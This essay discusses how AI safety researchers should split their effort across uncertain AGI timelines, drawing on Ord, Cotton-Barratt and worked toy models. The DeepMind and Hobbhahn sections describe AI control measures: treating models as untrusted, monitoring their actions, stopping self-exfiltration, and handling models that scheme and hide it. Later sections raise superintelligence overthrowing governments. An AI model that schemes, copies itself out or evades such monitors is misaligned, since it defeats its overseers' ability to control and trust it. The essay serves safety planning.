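Ord compares people to the nearsighted because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see its form, its likelihood and what would help. He imagines a researcher who thinks AI is the greatest threat to humanity's survival and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that some other threat was greater, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Her choice would have been reasonable, but she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew this.

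Several ordinary risks like these can combine into a large loss. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of happening, her work would have only a one in sixteen chance of keeping its full value.

Nearsightedness is much less of a problem for resources such as money, political influence and people with general skills, because they are useful whichever danger turns out to matter most. Ord therefore thought it made sense to build them up early and use them later.

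### What pays best early

Ord named three kinds of work that gain from an early start. The first is setting the field's direction, because each year spent going the wrong way wastes more effort. His example is a movement that trains specialists in one danger when it needs people who can deal with several. The second is lasting self-improvement, such as getting a degree at the start of a career instead of near the end. The third is growth. Money invested at a few per cent a year doubles in two or three decades, and a movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached most of the people who are easily persuaded. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

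The hundred hours depend on the movement having a long time to grow. At 20% a year, a movement takes about 25 years to become a hundred times larger, and in three years it grows by only 73%. When Ord wrote, a survey of 174 experts had found a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, with a subgroup of leading researchers giving 2050. He therefore assumed that 25 to 35 years remained. He recommended concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the next decade, then doing more of the specific research.

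Ord allowed for exceptions. People might need some early research to find out whether a danger was real, to win academic respect for the subject, or to keep a movement's supporters interested. Some research also has to happen in stages, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last point, because the business examples he knew needed a head start of only a couple of years. He also warned that a movement that grew too fast might lose its values or collapse.

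Ord's own career offers some evidence for the value of growth. His 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* describes how he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to the poorest countries. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he estimates that this has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by giving alone. In about 2016 he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples because they succeeded. People forget the movements that failed, so the average return on starting one is probably much lower.

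### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

A year later, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more specific research straight away. Many people, including people still at school, will have the chance to prepare for an AGI that arrives in fifty years, but only those already in the field can prepare for one that arrives soon. If fewer people will ever work on the early case, each is likely to make more difference to it.

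This relies on diminishing returns, which Cotton-Barratt derived from not knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose making AGI safe might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that x researcher-years are enough is then

ln(x/10) / ln(1,000)

The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years raises it by a third, and so does going from 1,000 to 10,000, which takes a hundred times as much additional work. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the number already completed.

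Cotton-Barratt then compared preparing for AGI "soon", which meant within 20 years of 2015, with preparing for AGI in the five decades after that. The value of extra work on the soon case (S) relative to the later one (L) is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort people will devote to the problem before AGI arrives. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the three ratios. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, AGI is about a fifth as likely to come soon as later, but extra work on the soon case is worth more than three times as much.

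Cotton-Barratt's other model assumed that research attracts more research, so that a 1% increase in the work on a problem today is still a 1% increase decades later. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The median guess was that the soon problem had received a third as much work as the later one, so the same amount of extra work would be three times as large a percentage increase. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes the later case about one and a half times as valuable to work on. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

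The results are very rough because the guesses varied so much. With the most extreme answers to each question, the ratio in his direct model could be as low as 0.12 or as high as 153. He concluded only that neither kind of work was likely to be better by several orders of magnitude, and weakly favoured doing more for the soon case. He also suspected that people would neglect the soon case out of embarrassment, because if AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will very probably look foolish.

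Cotton-Barratt counts any date up to 2035 as soon. His colleagues thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by then. Legg and Hassabis both now expect it well before 2035, so early arrival has become the case that many people in the field consider most urgent.

### A toy model

A small example shows how the arguments from growth and neglect combine. Suppose there are 100 safety researchers, and AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. If x of them prepare for the early case and the others for the late one, and returns are logarithmic, the value of their work is

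V = 0.3 ln x + 0.7 ln(100 − x)

The best split is the point where moving one more person would gain as much in the early case as it loses in the late one:

0.3/x = 0.7/(100 − x)

This gives x = 30, so the researchers should divide 30 to 70, in line with the probabilities.

Now suppose that 400 more researchers will join before a late AGI and prepare for it. The late term becomes 0.7 ln(500 − x), and the condition becomes

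0.3/x = 0.7/(500 − x)

The solution is x = 150, but there are only 100 people. Even when all 100 prepare for the early case, the last person adds 0.3/100 = 0.003 by doing so, compared with 0.7/400 = 0.00175 by preparing for the late case. All 100 should therefore prepare for an early AGI, even though a late one is more than twice as likely.

Ord's argument about growth changes this. Suppose each unit of long-term work done now becomes five units by the time a late AGI arrives, because it trains or attracts other people. Then

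V = 0.3 ln x + 0.7 ln(5(100 − x) + 400)

and the best split satisfies

0.3/x = 3.5/(900 − 5x)

Multiplying out gives 270 − 1.5x = 3.5x, so x = 54 and the best split is 54 to 46. The five units here include the original one. If the original unit produced five more, making six, the best split would be 50 to 50.

All these cases follow one formula. If p is the chance of an early AGI, N the number of newcomers and k the number of later units that each early unit of long-term work becomes, the best number to assign to the early case is

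x = p(100 + N/k)

up to a maximum of 100.

| Chance of early AGI | Newcomers | Later units per early unit | Prepare for early AGI | Prepare for late AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 30% | 400 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 400 | 5 | 54 | 46 |
| 30% | 400 | 10 | 42 | 58 |
| 10% | 400 | 5 | 18 | 82 |
| 50% | 400 | 5 | 90 | 10 |

Safety researchers have a reason to focus now on the possibility that AGI arrives early, because people who join the field later will work on the case where it arrives late. They also have a reason to start long-term work now, because its benefits compound over time.

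The exact split matters less than it appears to from the table. With 400 newcomers, fivefold growth and a 30% chance of early AGI, assigning anywhere from 30 to 80 people to the early case does no more harm than losing about 5% of all the research. The large losses come from assigning almost no one to one of the cases.

### What the toy model leaves out

Much safety work would help whether AGI arrives early or late. For example, a method for catching deception in today's models might still work on their successors. If half of every unit of work on the early case also counted towards the late one, the best share of effort for the early case would rise from 30% to 60%, assuming no newcomers and no growth.

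The logarithm also makes having nobody work on the early case infinitely bad, which no one should believe. It can also overstate the value of a small effort. If the early problem needs at least 500 researcher-years and AGI is two years away, 100 researchers can supply only 200, and all of that effort might be wasted. They would then do better to prepare for a late AGI, or to try to slow the early one down, an option the model leaves out.

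In the model, people are interchangeable and can't change their choice. But researchers who spend three years preparing for an early AGI can switch to the late case if it doesn't arrive, so starting with the early case has a smaller downside than it seems, as long as their skills remain useful.

Some of the newcomers may be AI systems. If they do the equivalent of 10,000 people's research before a late AGI, the formula assigns all of today's researchers to the early case, even with fivefold growth. But their research helps only if people can trust it, so someone has to work out how to check it before these systems arrive. The most detailed current plans focus on this problem.

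### Google DeepMind's plan for short notice

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AGI from causing severe harm. Legg co-wrote the paper and leads the company's AGI Safety Council, which analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures, according to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah et al., 2025).

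The plan concerns Exceptional AGI, a system at least as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is well above Legg's minimal AGI. The plan's authors find it plausible that such a system will exist by 2030, but they are very uncertain, and the forecasts they review support that uncertainty. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In a survey a year later, the date was 2047.

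Because AGI might come soon, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" calls for "anytime" safety measures, which a company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them. These are methods that fit the way companies already train models. The paper acknowledges that they will have rough edges. Other methods might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but not be ready in time.

To make a model safe, developers must recognise bad behaviour, which gets harder as the model becomes cleverer than they are. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to help. Two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, who could penalise mistakes that a person alone would miss. Developers would use these judgements to train the model, concentrating on situations where it was likely to fail.

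They also prepare in case this training fails. A company would treat the model like an employee it doesn't trust, limiting the model's access and recording its actions. A fast monitoring program would check every action and send suspicious ones to a slower, more capable monitor.

The plan relies on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that AI's general capabilities won't jump far ahead without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. If this holds, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next. They also don't have to protect people yet against an arbitrarily powerful AI, and the plan leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work.

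This continuity is measured against the inputs to AI, so it doesn't limit how fast progress could be in calendar time. According to the paper, AI might automate research and set off runaway growth. If a step that now takes six months took a tenth as long, researchers would have about 18 days to test one generation before the next arrived. The paper proposes letting AI take over more of the safety work too, until it does the vast majority of the thinking. As progress sped up, the plan would depend more on trusting AI, and people would have less time to check it.

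In 2009 Legg complained that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI. The plan he co-wrote sixteen years later doesn't supply one, and he and his co-authors describe it as a research agenda with many open problems. They think slower work that could make AI safer is still worth investing in, including agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent should reason and choose), the science of why deep learning works, and mathematical proofs about software. They leave this work out of the main plan because a company that might build AGI within five years needs something it can use before then.

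They also call governance at least as important as the technical work. One developer's precautions against misuse achieve little if a criminal can switch to a less careful developer's model.

### A plan for AGI in 2027

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, made a stricter assumption in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan if this delayed it by no more than three months. By AGI he meant an AI that could replace a top researcher at such a company. He thought people should give this timeline at least a 10% chance, and was worried that no company had published a detailed plan for it.

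He expected a catastrophe unless the company met two goals. The first is to stop anyone from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself out. The second is to ensure that the first AI to speed up research dramatically isn't successfully scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own aims. If the company achieves both, it can use that AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, then use the results to make the next AI safe.

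Hobbhahn assumed that researchers would make no major breakthroughs and that governments would agree no important treaties. His top priorities were therefore better versions of things that already exist:

- reasoning that people can read, even if it doubles the cost of ordinary use and makes high-stakes use five times as expensive
- automatic monitoring of what models write and do
- controls that still work if a model is scheming and hides it
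- research into when and why models scheme
- tests of all these measures
- much stronger security

He wanted fundamental research to continue, but at a lower priority. He thought that with two or three years left, trying to understand the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet". He wondered whether researchers should write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, instead of doing many experiments themselves, though he hadn't thought this through.

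The plan would leave people very little time to check the AI's work. If AI does a hundred years of research in one year, people have less than four days to review each year's worth. They would have to rely on other AI systems for most of the review, and those systems might be scheming too.

One reader objected that Hobbhahn had left governments out, when nobody could be confident that Washington would stay uninvolved. A plan that included governments would have researchers demonstrate dangerous abilities to senior officials, prepare for emergencies, and decide in advance what the other companies should do if one of them pulled far ahead. The three bills before Congress by December 2026 suggest that the objection was a good one. People who had prepared proposals in early 2025 were better placed to influence those bills.

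Even a plan for AGI in 2027 includes some slow work. Hobbhahn expected several of the required security measures to take years to develop, so a company would have them in time only if it started before they seemed necessary.

### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord argues for patience in *Broad Timelines*. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks other people should be about as uncertain, because well-informed experts still disagree so much.

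Anyone this uncertain about the date should give some weight to work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a field or an organisation, doing basic research, writing a book, finishing a PhD or rising through a government department. Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon for it to matter. People who now work on the largest risks often tell him that it inspired them. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have an effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving first, so the book would lose only a fifth of its expected value.

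The same reasoning gives a general rule. If AGI has a probability q of arriving before a project pays off, and the project would then be useless, it keeps a fraction 1 − q of its value. It is the better choice if it would otherwise be more than

1/(1 − q)

times as good as the best quick alternative. For Ord's book, that is 1.25 times. If q is 65%, the project has to be nearly three times as good, and if q is 90%, ten times.

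Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their next best. He guesses that if someone's best project would take five to ten years, it would still be their best about half the time once they allowed for AGI. He also accepts that quick work deserves extra weight because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later.

He thinks most governments and academics do too little to prepare for an early AGI, but he suspects that safety professionals focus on that possibility too much. This is partly a guess, since he admits that nobody has a full picture of their work. His advice has changed less than his timeline. In 2014 he expected AGI in 25 to 35 years and wanted people to begin with growth, leaving most specific research until after about 2024. He now expects it in about 12 years, and still thinks the field undervalues slow projects.

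### Forecasters who disagree about the date

In November 2026 some well-known researchers expected dramatic changes much sooner than Ord did. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human preferences, gave a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slowed down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw it going wrong.

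Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together two forecasters whose views are further apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed on much more than Patel had expected. Both said the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence.

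The toy model suggests why they could agree. With 400 newcomers and fivefold growth, it would assign 90 of the 100 researchers to the early case at Kokotajlo's probability of 50%, and 36 at Erdil's 20%. But a compromise of 60 would be nearly as good for both, equivalent to losing about 6% of the research by Kokotajlo's probabilities and about 4% by Erdil's. They would lose much more by arguing about the date for years before anyone started work.

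One of their remaining disagreements was about how well future AI would treat people once it outnumbered and outthought them, and how much comfort to take from most current models seeming fairly nice. A researcher's answer can affect their choice of work more than the date does. If AI will probably be kind by default, security and preventing misuse deserve a larger share of the effort.

Ord disagreed with Christiano about what a newly built superintelligence could do. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord compared it to an extraordinarily bright graduate who could get an entry-level job anywhere but lacked the experience to run Apple. Gaining that experience might take six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people with very little chance of controlling it. Christiano's concern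 about control matters more for deciding when safety methods have to be ready. An AI might need years to learn how to run a company, but far less time to become good at hacking, which it can practise on computers.

Even so, Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Besides early preparation, he wants a moratorium on superintelligence, a ban that would last until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He prefers this to a pause, after which development would resume automatically.

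These forecasts also change quickly. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* reported that Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of AI as good as top human experts at almost everything before the next presidential term begins in January 2029. Eight months later, Kokotajlo gave more than 50% for a similar milestone. Patel's forecast changed even more. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expected it by 2030. Most of that change happened within three months. Someone who chose a five-year project based on his earlier estimate would have reason to reconsider within the first year, so the difficulty of changing course matters as well as the present odds.

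### Decisions that depend on the date

The best career choice depends heavily on when AGI arrives, but also on who is choosing. An experienced programmer who could join a team monitoring AI agents next month gives up a lot by starting a PhD. A student who still knows little about the field gives up much less, because their immediate alternatives are weaker. Ord recommends that people specialise, with some preparing for AGI next year and others for AGI after 2040. The best split applies to the field as a whole, so individual researchers don't have to divide their own time 54 to 46.

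Training other people works the same way. A mentor who spends a year teaching a newcomer makes up for the lost work only if the newcomer then does at least a year of useful work before AGI arrives. If AGI is 13 months away, a short course that moves skilled engineers into safety is a better use of the mentor's time. If AGI is ten years away, the newcomer could do nine years of work after that year of teaching, and add more by teaching others.

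Whether to work on basic theory is the hardest choice, because AI might soon do much of it. If AGI arrives in 2028, a mathematician starting now is unlikely to finish a theory of safe agents first. If it arrives in 2040, AI may overtake the mathematician's work long before then, though somebody will still have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the answers apply to real systems. This favours theory that would help people direct and check AI researchers, and weakens the case for long proofs that a machine could produce in a week. There is still reason to do some theory, since few people work on it and Shah and colleagues, who leave it out of their own plan, would like others to pursue it.

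In policy, the date affects whom to persuade and what to ask for. An AGI in 2028 would arrive under the current president and probably come from one of today's leading companies. By 2035 there will have been two more presidential elections, China may have built a strong chip industry, and high unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI laws. Ord told Wiblin that with two years left there would be no point in building a European alternative to American AI, but with ten it could be the most important project of all. He worries that people who expect AGI soon will give up their principles to please whoever is in power, and will regret it if AGI turns out to be ten years away.

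### Decisions that mostly don't

Some work is worth starting now on any of these timelines, most clearly security. Hobbhahn makes it a minimum requirement, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have it, and Shah and colleagues include it in their defence against both misuse and misalignment. Security takes years to build and doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, and a company that finishes early still protects its models from ordinary thieves.

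Finding ways to verify an international agreement is similar. Ord points out that when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their bombers, they sawed them in half on the runway and pulled the pieces apart so the other side's spy planes could see. People came up with this only after long thought, while many who now call an AI agreement impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a more detailed proposal from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both could inspect. Negotiators would need such a design ready if an accident suddenly made both governments willing to talk, whether in 2027 or 2037.

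Keeping AI's reasoning readable also appeals to people with very different timelines. Hobbhahn put it at the top of his plan for 2027. Ord, whose median is 2038, thinks research that made AI more capable by making its reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. He would like researchers to regard such work as shameful, as most now regard human cloning. But the value of readable reasoning could still depend on the date, because by 2035 AI may use a design with no written reasoning. Researchers who rely on readable reasoning should therefore keep working on methods that don't depend on reading it, such as Hobbhahn's controls for scheming models.
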